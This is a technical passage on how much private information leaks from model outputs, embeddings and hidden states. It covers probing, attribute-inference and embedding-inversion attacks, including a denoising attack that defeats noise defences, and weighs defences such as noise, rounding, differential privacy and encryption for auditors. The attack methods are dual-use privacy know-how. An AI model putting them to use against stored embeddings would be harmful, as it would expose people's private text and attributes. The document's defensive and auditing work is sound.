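Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the binning experiment and traced the compression to the tanh activation function, which squeezes any number between −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with the more widely used ReLU, information about the input kept rising in every ReLU layer.

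They explain the difference with a single neuron. Suppose its input x follows a standard bell curve, its output is tanh(wx), and the researcher sorts the output into 30 equal bins. About 9% of inputs land in the two outermost bins when w = 1, and about 87% do when w = 10. As training increases the weights, the binned output comes to resemble a coin flip and carries about 1 bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the neuron loses no information. A single ReLU neuron destroys information because it turns every negative input into zero, yet the binned estimate of its information only rises.

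Mutual information is no use for comparing layers without the bins, even though the bins aren't part of the network. In a network without noise, I(X;Z) is generally infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite set of N inputs that all produce different states, it is log₂ N in every layer and at every point in training, or 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. Much of the result therefore depends on the choice of bins. The smallest layer in the original network has two neurons. With 30 bins for each neuron, there are only 900 possible binned states, too few to tell all 4,096 patterns apart whatever the network does.

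Saxe and colleagues also found no reliable link between compression and performance. Tanh networks trained on less data compressed their inputs and still overfitted, while some linear networks did well on new data without compressing their inputs. Compression occurred even with full-batch gradient descent, which doesn't use random sampling, so random sampling can't be the cause.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the choice of bins by training networks whose activations take only 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly. On the same 4,096 patterns, the output layer compressed in every case. The last hidden layer also compressed in tanh networks, but no hidden layer did in ReLU networks. On handwritten digits, a network with a hidden layer of just two neurons compressed slightly and classified about 90% of the digits correctly. Wider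 networks classified more than 95% correctly and lost almost no information before the output layer.

The earlier studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list are also inconclusive. Six found compression, six didn't, and nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains some of the variation. It reports that the same ReLU network compressed from some random starting weights and not from others. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which ReLU networks compressed only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

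This dispute is now mostly of historical interest, and much of it concerned networks with a few dozen neurons. It still matters in practice because a falling estimate of I(X;Z) is evidence about a leak only if the bins or noise used in the estimate match rounding or noise that the deployed system applies.

### A classifier that loses nothing until the last step

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that a network doesn't have to discard information to classify well. Each block of their network holds two halves, a and b, and computes

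a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. (Some blocks also rearrange the numbers, which is easy to undo.) To run the block backwards, one reads off b = a′ and calculates a = b′ − F(b). Suppose a = 3, b = 5 and F(5) = 7. The block outputs 5 and 10. Going back, b is 5, F(5) is again 7, and a is 10 − 7 = 3. F itself can be impossible to invert, because the block only ever computes it forwards.

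In two versions of i-RevNet, the output of every layer determines the input photograph exactly, up to the point where the network averages over positions and computes the class scores. One version had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as an ordinary ResNet, but it used 181 million parameters compared with the ResNet's 26 million. The other version, with 29 million parameters, had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for the most similar conventional network.

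This refutes the idea that discarding information is necessary, but it doesn't show how much ordinary networks discard, since Jacobsen and colleagues built theirs to be invertible. Their analysis of the network is more widely relevant. As photographs pass through its layers, the network pulls those of the same class closer together and pushes the classes apart. Shrinking irrelevant differences gives it most of the benefit that people attribute to discarding information.

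### A weakened feature is still there

Saxe and colleagues saw similar shrinking in a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. Information about the 70 rose at first and then fell, while information about the input as a whole increased. To get finite numbers, they added random noise of a fixed size to each hidden state in their calculations, though the network itself had none.

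With noise of variance 1, an input of variance 1 that reaches a neuron with weight w provides

½ log₂(1 + w²) bits

With w = 3, this is 1.66 bits. With w = 0.1, it is 0.007 bits. An attacker who gets the hidden state without noise can still divide by 0.1 and recover the input exactly, even though the low value suggests that the input was removed. Small differences can also be recovered after neural collapse. If two cats give a neuron values of 10.01 and 10.03, a probe that rescales its inputs can separate them. If the system stores the values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 10 and the difference is lost.

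In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen studied how training changes what a network represents, using artificial images in which they controlled features such as shape, texture and colour. Training made the feature the task needed easier to read from the network than before training, and made irrelevant features harder to read without removing them entirely. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network mainly represented the one that had been easier to read before training. What a network represents therefore depends on the architecture and the data as well as the task.

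### What overlearning experiments recovered

Song and Shmatikov use the word "overlearning" for a model that learns to recognise attributes its task never called for. Identifying people from a gender classifier was one of seven experiments. In each, they trained a small neural network to read the attribute from the model's last hidden layer. They then repeated the attack on "censored" models, which they had trained to hide the attribute:

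| Task | Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary model | Adversarial censoring | Information-theoretic censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender, from a face | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
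| Author's age, from a tweet | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested |
| Score, from a review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | not tested |
| Identity, from a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

The race result is the clearest test of the claim because race and gender, the task's label, were nearly independent in the data. Some of the other attributes determine the task's label. A person's identity fixes the gender label, and a scene's type fixes whether it is indoors or outdoors, although Song and Shmatikov say that none of the attributes is a finer version of the labels. Race was also almost as easy to read when every face in the training set belonged to one race, with accuracy between 60.8% and 62.0% depending on the race. A developer therefore can't prevent this kind of leak by holding an attribute constant in the training data.

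They also "re-purposed" the models by attaching a new classifier to an existing layer and training the result to predict the attribute, using a training set only 2% to 10% as large as the original. The re-purposed models were more accurate than models trained from scratch on the same small set, by 7 to 15 percentage points for identifying faces and 7 to 13 for identifying authors of tweets. For medical records, the differences ranged from −1.2 to +0.4 points, although the paper says that re-purposed models always did better. Successful re-purposing is weaker evidence that the layer already represented the attribute than a successful probe on a frozen layer, because further training can build new features out of general ones such as edges and textures.

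### Why censoring mostly failed

Adversarial censoring trains the model against a second network that tries to read the attribute. The model earns a reward for getting the task right and a penalty whenever the second network succeeds. Information-theoretic censoring instead trains the model to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;S)

where S is the attribute. This is the bottleneck objective with the weights rearranged and one more penalty.

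Both methods usually left much of the attribute readable, and they also reduced accuracy on the task. For tweets, adversarial censoring lowered accuracy on the task, predicting the author's age, by 18 points, but lowered accuracy on the attribute, the author's identity, by only 4. A new attack then undid part of the censoring by learning to translate the censored states into those of a model trained to recognise the attribute. For faces, it raised identification from 30.2% to 40.4%, above the 33.7% from the uncensored model. The paper gives the gain as 12.2 points, which doesn't match these figures, but the result is above 33.7% on either reading. The 33.7% figure must therefore have understated what the uncensored model's hidden states held.

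The scene experiment is an exception that the paper does not discuss. With 365 equally common types of scene, one random guess is right 0.27% of the time, and five different guesses include the right type 1.37% of the time. The reported baseline is 1.37%, so the figures probably measure how often the right scene was among the top five guesses. Someone who knew only whether the scene was indoors would then succeed about 2.7% of the time. Information-theoretic censoring reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3%, and the translation attack raised it only to 3.1%. Censoring also lowered accuracy on the task by 1.6 percentage points. Censoring can therefore come close to working against a particular attack, but an auditor learns nothing from this about attributes that nobody thought to censor.

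Censoring one layer also leaves the others exposed. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the gender classifier, re-purposing an earlier layer still beat training from scratch by up to 7 points. Censoring the early layers blocked this, but at the strongest setting it reduced accuracy on gender by 20 to 45 points.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Most of the methods for judging probes come from work on language between 2019 and 2021. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in 2019 that a powerful probe can learn the answers itself. Their control task gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every occurrence of "dog", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 71% on the control, while a neural network probe scores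 97% and 93%, their selectivities are 26 and 4 points. The neural network probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence of how the model organises language. Low selectivity does not rule out a privacy risk, however, because an attacker can memorise word lists too.

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the presence of linguistic information in a hidden state is close to trivial. If a hidden state preserves the whole sentence, it contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. They assumed that hidden states preserve the sentence, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved this for decoder-only models under certain conditions. Because the information is already present in such a model, a probe measures how easy it is to extract.

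In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models encode only what their task needs. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense or grammatical number couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still predict these properties well above chance, even when the properties varied like random noise. Pretrained word vectors supplied some of this information before training on the task. Probing the untrained or only pretrained model is therefore a useful control, because it shows how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't come from training on the task.

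### Removing a property and watching the answer

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers remove it and see whether the answer changes. A common method trains a linear probe, takes the direction w that the probe relies on, and subtracts that direction from each hidden state h:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

If a linear probe reads a property along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and the model's internal state is h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2, and subtracting 2w from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered states and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing. Elazar and colleagues did this to the language model BERT in 2021 and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much removing that property affected BERT's performance.

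Blank and colleagues' subliminal learning experiment follows the same logic by removing the "cat" direction. The removal is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's ability to detect it.

Removal tests can wrongly suggest that a model uses a property, or that it doesn't. A linear removal method misses anything that linear probes can't read. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for patients with diabetes, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else, with all four pairs equally common. The average state is the same in both groups, so the method finds nothing to remove, but a small neural network can read the diagnosis perfectly. If the model uses the diagnosis, the test will wrongly suggest that it doesn't. Even when a method does remove a property, later layers may rebuild it from other positions in the text.

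The opposite error occurs when removing a property damages something else. If long hair and gender share a direction, deleting "gender" also deletes hair length, and the answer may change for that reason alone. The altered states may also be unlike any the model normally produces. Removing an equal number of random directions gives a baseline for general damage, but not for damage to correlated features. Swapping is often a cleaner test. The researcher takes two inputs that differ only in the property, copies the relevant part of one hidden state into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. This keeps the values within their normal range, but it requires inputs that differ in only one respect.

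### Language models in 2026

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case that models discard information their task doesn't need. It follows the language model OLMo2 through training. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions first gained information about the following text and then lost information about the preceding text, as the bottleneck theory predicts. The 1-billion-parameter version never lost much information about the preceding text. Across 47 open models, the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks, where X is the preceding text, Y is the following text and Z is the model's internal representation.

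A ratio of 1 here doesn't mean that residual information is zero. The split into task and residual information requires Z to depend only on X. Conklin and colleagues use only the last one to four tokens as X, because longer sequences rarely repeat, but the hidden state depends on up to 512 tokens. Their estimate also compares the direction of each hidden state with a set of random directions and averages over all layers, so small differences between states barely affect it. They don't claim to measure the true entropy. Their results are compatible with the finding that every prompt leaves a distinct state, since training may well simplify the broad arrangement of hidden states while leaving enough fine detail to identify the prompt.

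Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested the outputs themselves. They showed three models that accept images a scene of simple objects and asked a question such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?", to be answered in one word. Linear probes then tried to read other facts about the scene from the scores for that word. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

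| What the probe reads | Guessing | Best hidden state | 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | About 30–40 logits | 15 times as many logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the target (accuracy) | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Size of the target (accuracy) | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Position of the target, on a 3 × 3 grid (accuracy) | 11% | 37% | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

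The two logits that decide the answer come close to the bottleneck theory's ideal, because they reveal little about the target and almost nothing about the rest of the scene. A few dozen more logits reveal the target's colour and often its size, even when the question mentioned neither. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, such attributes don't in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no", so the output contains information that the answer doesn't use. When they limited the probe to the top 20 logits for each reply, accuracy fell to at most 48% for colour and 67% for size, which is still above chance.

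Some of the information about other objects may come from the question instead of the image. The researchers described each target with the fewest words that single it out, and crowded scenes need longer descriptions. A probe trained on the question alone would show how much of the information the question provides.

Like text encoders, general-purpose language models have no agreed target Y. As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, they have to support tasks that nobody knows in advance. The cylinder's colour is irrelevant to "Is there a cylinder?" but essential if the user then asks about it. "Only what the task needs" has a definite meaning for a particular request and output, but hardly any for a chat model's hidden states in general. Researchers who want a language model to discard detail still add a bottleneck. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*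 (2026) places one between the last hidden states and the output layer, on the assumption that those states otherwise keep fine-grained information about individual tokens.

### Evidence that would justify the claim

An auditor can test the claim for one layer and one output as follows:

1. **Fix the terms.** State the task, the exact numbers that the system stores or sends, and a list of properties that should be irrelevant. For a chat model, tie the task to a type of request.
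2. **Set the baselines.** Measure how well the correct answer alone predicts each property. If the input includes a question, add the question to the baseline. Probe an untrained copy of the network as well.
3. **Strengthen the probes until they stop improving.** Start with linear probes, move on to neural networks, and increase the training data at each stage. Include a property that the output certainly contains, to check that the probes work at all.
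4. **Look for properties that nobody listed.** Try to match outputs to inputs within a single class, as in the identification test for images.
5. **Edit the inputs.** Change one irrelevant property, such as the background of a photograph, and compare the outputs before and after at full precision. Any difference that depends on the edit is a possible leak.
6. **Test use separately.** Remove the property, swap it between matched inputs, and compare the effect with that of random edits. Repeat this at several layers.

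The results limit what the developer can claim. Suppose the correct answer alone predicts race 45.0% of the time, and the strongest probe is right about 45.6% of 10,000 new photographs. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the probe's true accuracy could be as high as about 46.6%. The developer can then say that these probes gained at most about 1.6 points over the baseline. If 500 background edits leave the predicted label unchanged, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the scores that determine the label may have changed with every edit.

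The unqualified claim that an output contains "only task-relevant features" is true only if all inputs with the same correct answer produce each possible output with the same probability. A label from a classifier that never makes mistakes meets this condition. Showing that logits, embeddings or hidden states meet it would require a proof, because probes can test only the properties and attacks that someone has thought of.

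## Reducing the leak and testing the reduction

A developer can reduce residual information by giving out less, by distorting what the system gives out, by training the model to hold less, or by encrypting its outputs. Each measure hinders some attacks and leaves others open:

| Measure | Main cost | Attacks it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only a label or a few top scores | Users lose most of the confidence scores | Image inversion, attribute inference | A few bits per output, which can be enough for one attribute |
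| Withhold log-probabilities | Customers can't check the model's confidence | Prompt inversion from probabilities | Inversion from replies, subliminal leakage |
| Add noise to embeddings or round them | Slightly worse search, if the change is small | Text inversion by attackers who don't adapt | Attackers who retrain or have a list of candidates |
| Average neighbouring token vectors | Less accurate answers | Inversion of hidden states | The facts that the answer depends on |
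| Train the model to hide an attribute | Less accurate answers | Inference of that attribute | Every other attribute |
| Train with differential privacy | Less accurate models, more computation | Membership inference on training data | Inputs at the time of use |
| Search encrypted vectors | Time and network traffic | Inversion and attribute inference by the host | Anyone with the keys, and patterns of access |

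### Giving out less

When a system gives out less, counting its possible outputs often gives a low upper limit on the leak. A label from 1,000 classes, for example, reveals at most 9.97 bits. The same method works for compressed embeddings. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) trains a network to compress an embedding of 768 numbers into a 128-bit code. At 3 bits per token, a 300-token document carries about 900 bits, so no attack can reliably recover such documents in full from their codes. But a code could still identify a 32-token note, which carries only about 96 bits, or reveal a diagnosis, which takes only a few bits.

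The codes are too coarse to rank documents well. Hua and Xiao use them to pick a few hundred to about 2,000 candidates per query, then rank those by their full embeddings. This second step keeps search quality at 95% to 98% of its original level, but the system still has to store the full embeddings.

### Adding noise

Morris and colleagues tested noise as a defence against vec2text. To each of the 768 numbers in a GTR-base embedding, they added a random number from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the noise level. They then ran vec2text with ten corrections. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

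| Noise level | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search quality falls by 2% and BLEU falls to 13% of its former value. At 0.1, search stops working. (The paper's prose says that a level of 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10%, but its table shows those results at 0.001.)

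The same noise can ruin an inversion and barely affect a search because vec2text works by matching the whole vector, while search depends on a few similarities between vectors and queries. Noise at 0.01 moves a vector by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, which is a lot for a vector of length 1. But the direction is random, so the vector's similarity to any one query changes by only about 0.01.

The test overstates how well the defence works because Morris and colleagues trained their attack only on clean embeddings, as they acknowledge. A real attacker who can query the noisy encoder can train on noisy embeddings without extra effort.

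Noise at this level also does little against an attacker who has a list of candidates. In the example of the clinic whose notes follow a template, suppose the attacker can run the encoder without noise. Two notes that differ only in the surname might have a cosine similarity of 0.99, which puts their embeddings about 0.14 apart. For the wrong note to look closer, the noise would have to exceed 0.07 along the line between them, or seven standard deviations, which practically never happens. At a similarity of 0.999, each wrong surname would rank above the right one about 1.3% of the time, so on average about 130 of 10,000 wrong surnames would do so.

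### Rounding to 8 bits

Rounding has no noise level to tune, and it saves storage. Seputis, Langerak and colleagues rounded each number in GTR-base embeddings to 8 bits and tested the effect on five collections. Search quality fell by at most 2%, while BLEU fell by 24% to 68%. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59 to 19 and search quality did not change.

This drop is surprisingly large. If the largest number in a vector is 0.2, rounding to 8 bits typically moves each number by about 0.0005. That is half the noise level that lowered vec2text's BLEU by only 10%. Something else in the test may have contributed, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on the result.

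Seputis and colleagues used the published inverter without retraining it, and they warn that an attacker could train one on rounded vectors. A vector of 768 numbers at 8 bits each still has 6,144 bits, compared with at most 479 for a 32-token passage. Rounding also gives the same result every time for the same text, so an attacker with a list of candidate texts can round their embeddings in the same way and look for an exact match.

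### An attack trained to remove the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested noise against an attacker who adapts to it. The attacker can send texts to the encoder but gets only noisy vectors back. The attacker knows that the noise follows a bell curve and can estimate its level to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times.

Simply retraining vec2text on noisy vectors doesn't help much, because each correction compares two of them. The target has its own noise and the embedding of the guess has fresh noise, so the difference between them carries noise of length 0.39 instead of 0.28. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and the noise dominates. The new attack therefore cleans both vectors first. It has four stages:

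1. Train a denoiser on noisy vectors alone.
2. Train an inverter to write text from the denoised vectors.
3. Train the denoiser and the inverter together, so that the denoiser preserves what the inverter needs.
4. Train a corrector that compares the denoised target with the denoised embedding of each guess.

The first stage seems impossible, since the attacker never sees a clean vector to aim for. It relies on a result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If r(y) is the change that the denoiser makes to a noisy vector y, and σ is the noise level, the attacker minimises the average of

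‖r(y)‖² + 2σ² div r(y)

where div r(y) adds up how fast each number in r changes with the matching number in y. Up to a constant, this average equals the squared error against the clean vectors. Suppose the clean values are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 3, the noise has variance 1, and the denoiser multiplies its input by a. The average is then 4(a − 1)² + 2(a − 1), which is lowest at a = 0.75. Someone who could see the clean values would choose the same multiplier, 3/(3 + 1).

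Wang and colleagues trained on up to seven million texts and tested on passages of up to 32 tokens, with a noise level of 0.01:

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text, trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| vec2text, retrained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
| Denoiser without joint training | 36.2 | 72.1 | 26.9 | 58.5 |
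| All four stages | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |
| vec2text with no noise to overcome | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |

Noise seems to lower BLEU on GTR-base by 49 points when the attacker doesn't adapt, but it lowers BLEU by only 14 points against the full attack.

The attack also worked on kinds of text that were not in its training data. These are the BLEU scores on GTR-base:

| Test texts | vec2text retrained on noise | All four stages | No noise |
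|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts collected by Anthropic | 21.3 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Python code | 19.3 | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 17.4 | 48.7 | 66.9 |
| Climate claims | 13.8 | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| News | 5.3 | 7.9 | 10.2 |

More noise weakened the attack only gradually. An attack trained for a noise level of 0.01 had a BLEU score of 49.3 at 0.005, 46.3 at 0.015 and 39.7 at 0.02. Wang and colleagues did not measure search quality at these levels, and Morris and colleagues tested no levels between 0.01 and 0.1, where there may be a better balance between weakening the attack and preserving search quality.

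A noise level is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vectors. The same noise left GTE-base vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.966 to the clean ones, but GTR-base vectors with only 0.918, which implies lengths of about 1 and 0.64 respectively.

A real attacker might do better than this, because GTR-base and GTE-base are public. Anyone can embed guesses without noise and train a denoiser on matched clean and noisy vectors. Zhang and colleagues gave their ZSinvert attack a clean encoder, and noise at 0.01 hardly affected it. Token F1 on GTR-base was 54 with and without noise. When Wang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on noisy GTR-base vectors, token F1 was only 15. The lack of a clean encoder may explain the gap, though the studies also used different texts.

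### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that, unlike a test, also covers future attacks. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, give the version for a person who adds noise before sharing anything. A random mechanism M has ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of outputs,

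Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

A small ε means that every input produces nearly the same distribution of outputs. If the input is one of N equally likely candidates, the definition implies that no attacker can identify the right one with probability above e^ε/N. For 10,000 surnames, this limit is 0.027% at ε = 1 and 1.5% at ε = 5. Above about ε = 9.2, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection.

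The same limit applies to the search engine. Suppose a user sends the noisy embedding of a query, and only one document in a million is the right result. At ε = 5, the service can return that document at most 0.015% of the time. Reliable success requires an ε of at least ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, which is too high to protect the surname. Useful settings for single texts are hard to find because search has to distinguish between texts that local differential privacy makes look alike.

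Metric differential privacy is a weaker version that replaces ε with ε × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two embeddings, so only similar texts have to be hard to tell apart. The usual mechanism adds Laplace noise, whose average length is the number of dimensions divided by ε. For 768 dimensions and ε = 10, the noise is on average about 77 times as long as a unit vector. Reducing the noise to 0.28, its length in the vec2text test, requires an ε of about 2,770. For two notes with embeddings 0.14 apart, the guarantee then allows the probabilities of a given output to differ by a factor of about e³⁹⁰, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice.

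Researchers do use settings this large. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tests ways of rewriting texts under local differential privacy with ε between 250 and 2,500. Methods that replace single tokens had a smaller stated ε than the others but a higher measured privacy loss. They kept the text more useful but hid the writer's gender less well. Ranking defences by their stated ε can therefore put them in the wrong order.

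Tsai and colleagues let the user name a concept to protect, such as symptoms. Their method learns which dimensions change when the matching words are missing from a sentence, and adds most of the noise to those dimensions. In their tests, this leaked less than evenly spread noise and did less harm to other tasks. They describe the guarantee as equivalent to that of ordinary Laplace noise up to constant factors, but those factors can be large. With the smallest noise setting they allow, the exponent in the guarantee can be 1,000 times as large along an unprotected dimension, so the method offers little protection for anything the user didn't name.

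For a training record, M is the whole training procedure, and x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one record. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum before every update. The definition then implies that any membership test satisfies

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test can find at most 0.27% of members if ε = 1 and 2% if ε = 3. At ε = 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit. These figures leave out δ, the small extra probability that DP-SGD's guarantee also allows. Useful values of ε are easier to reach here than for an embedding of a single record, because a model learns from many records at once and modest noise can hide the effect of one.

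### Averaging token vectors and adding noise

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (April 2026), Yoon, Park and colleagues tested a system in which users never send their prompts as text. An encoder on the user's device computes one vector per token, averages each run of four vectors and adds Laplace noise with ε = 75. A language model on the server, trained to read these vectors, writes the answer.

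With an 8-billion-parameter model, noise lowered average accuracy on two medical sets and one legal set from 93% to 73%. Accuracy fell by 4 points on the legal questions but by 34 on Pri-DDX, a set of invented patient descriptions with a question about the likely diagnosis. Most of the privacy tests used Pri-DDX.

The paper's main attacker trained on clean vectors, and its reconstructions had a ROUGE-L below 25. In an appendix, an adapted attacker that trained on noisy vectors had a ROUGE-L of 44 with averages of four vectors, 34 with eight and 18 with sixteen.

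Some of that 44 probably comes from the template that all the descriptions share. In one example, the adapted attacker described a 46-year-old man as a 6-year-old woman and missed his pancreatitis. But it correctly listed diabetes, obesity, cough, pain and skin lesions. These are common conditions, so it may have guessed them. Yoon and colleagues report how often an attacker recovered each attribute (10% for symptoms and under 1% for age), but not for the adapted attacker. A shuffled control would show how much the adapted attacker guessed.

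The formal guarantee adds little. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, so the exponent can reach 150 for each averaged vector. A 106-token prompt produces 27 of these vectors, for a possible total of 4,050. The rival method that replaces individual words had much lower accuracy (28%), but its total was 150 for the whole prompt, so the two methods were not compared at equal privacy.

The server also writes the answer, so it learns the likely diagnosis however well the vectors hide the wording. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect the output.

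### Searching vectors the server can't read

Encrypting a database protects it from a thief who doesn't have the key. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested the vec2text attack on encrypted vectors, which are indistinguishable from random numbers, so the attack can't recover the text from them. But a server normally has to decrypt vectors to search them, and then it can read them.

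Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on numbers without decrypting them. With the method in *GoldenRetriever* (2026), one query takes about 1,000 seconds for 20 documents. The time grows in proportion to the number of documents, so a query over a million would take about 19 months. The server also holds the document embeddings unencrypted, so the method protects only the query.

Hua and Xiao use secret sharing, which is much faster. To share a bit with the value 1, the owner draws a random bit, say 0, and gives it to one server. The other server gets 0 XOR 1 = 1. Each server sees only a random bit, but the two bits together determine the original. The servers can compare shared bits without exchanging messages, but they must communicate for every multiplication. Scoring a million full embeddings takes 768 million multiplications, 9.4 minutes and about 88 gigabytes of traffic per query.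 With the 128-bit codes, the same step takes about half a second and 86 megabytes. Full searches of collections of 383,000 to 5.4 million documents took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds over a fast connection.

The two servers still learn which documents are candidates for each query. Documents that often appear together are probably similar, and Hua and Xiao could measure a weak signal of this kind. If the servers pool their shares, they can read every embedding. The user's device also receives the candidates' embeddings in full, so someone who controls it can collect them and run vec2text on them.

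### Judging a defence

An auditor should first decide how much loss of usefulness is acceptable, for instance 2% of search quality on the system's own documents, and then test each defence at its strongest setting within that limit. Without a common limit, a defence can look good just because it does more damage. The auditor should check the loss separately for each kind of task, since an average can obscure a result like the one on Pri-DDX.

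Tests of a defence should assume that the attacker knows everything about it except the random numbers it draws. *TextCrafter* (2025) counts a defence as successful if, first, reconstructions become less similar to the original text by a set amount and, second, the altered embedding stays close to the original embedding and gives the same result on the task. The first condition refers to one particular decoder, so an auditor should apply it to the best attacker available after retraining on protected vectors. That attacker should have a denoiser if the defence adds noise and a clean encoder if the encoder is public.

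The auditor should also check whether an attacker can get several noisy copies of the same embedding. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise from 0.01 to 0.001, and at 0.001 even the unadapted vec2text kept 90% of its BLEU score. A system should therefore draw the noise once per text and store the noisy embedding.

Wording scores alone can miss a leak. When Zhang and colleagues inverted embeddings of Enron emails from one encoder, token F1 was 22, but GPT-4 judged that 92% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. That criterion is lenient, but one reconstruction did name St. Lucie and mention both the printing and the picture that was making money, much as the original had. The auditor should retrain probes for sensitive attributes on the protected vectors, count recovered names, and run the candidate-list test, because the small amount of noise that disrupts wording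 may leave the results of all three nearly unchanged. Projecting out the direction that a linear probe uses can also leave a leak, because a neural network may still recover the attribute.

Defences are best compared by plotting leakage against usefulness, with one curve per defence and one point per setting. Leakage at each point is the highest score that any attack achieved, and a shuffled control shows the score that guessing alone would reach. If the curves for two defences cross, the better choice depends on how much accuracy the system can lose. Published results rarely include the data needed for such a plot. For example, Yoon and colleagues report how accuracy falls with larger averages on the legal questions (from 90% to 76%), but give the adapted attacker's scores for the medical ones.

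## Deciding how to handle stored scores, embeddings and hidden states

An organisation that stores embeddings or hidden states has to decide whether to protect them like the text they came from. In the European Union, this decision depends largely on whether they are personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If they are, the organisation needs a legal basis for holding them, and people can ask to see the data about them or have it deleted.

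It is often easy to tell whether a stored score is personal data. If a clinic files a diabetes risk score under a patient's number, the score is personal data because it describes the patient, whether or not anyone can reconstruct the model's inputs from it. The same is true of an embedding filed under a patient's number. It is harder to tell whether an embedding is personal data when its holder has only the vector.

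### Means reasonably likely to be used

EU law treats a person as identifiable if the organisation, or someone else, could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used. The assessment must consider the cost and time required, the available technology and how that technology is developing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) repeated in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* that a means doesn't count if the real risk of identification is insignificant because the law forbids it or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

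The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which winds down failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

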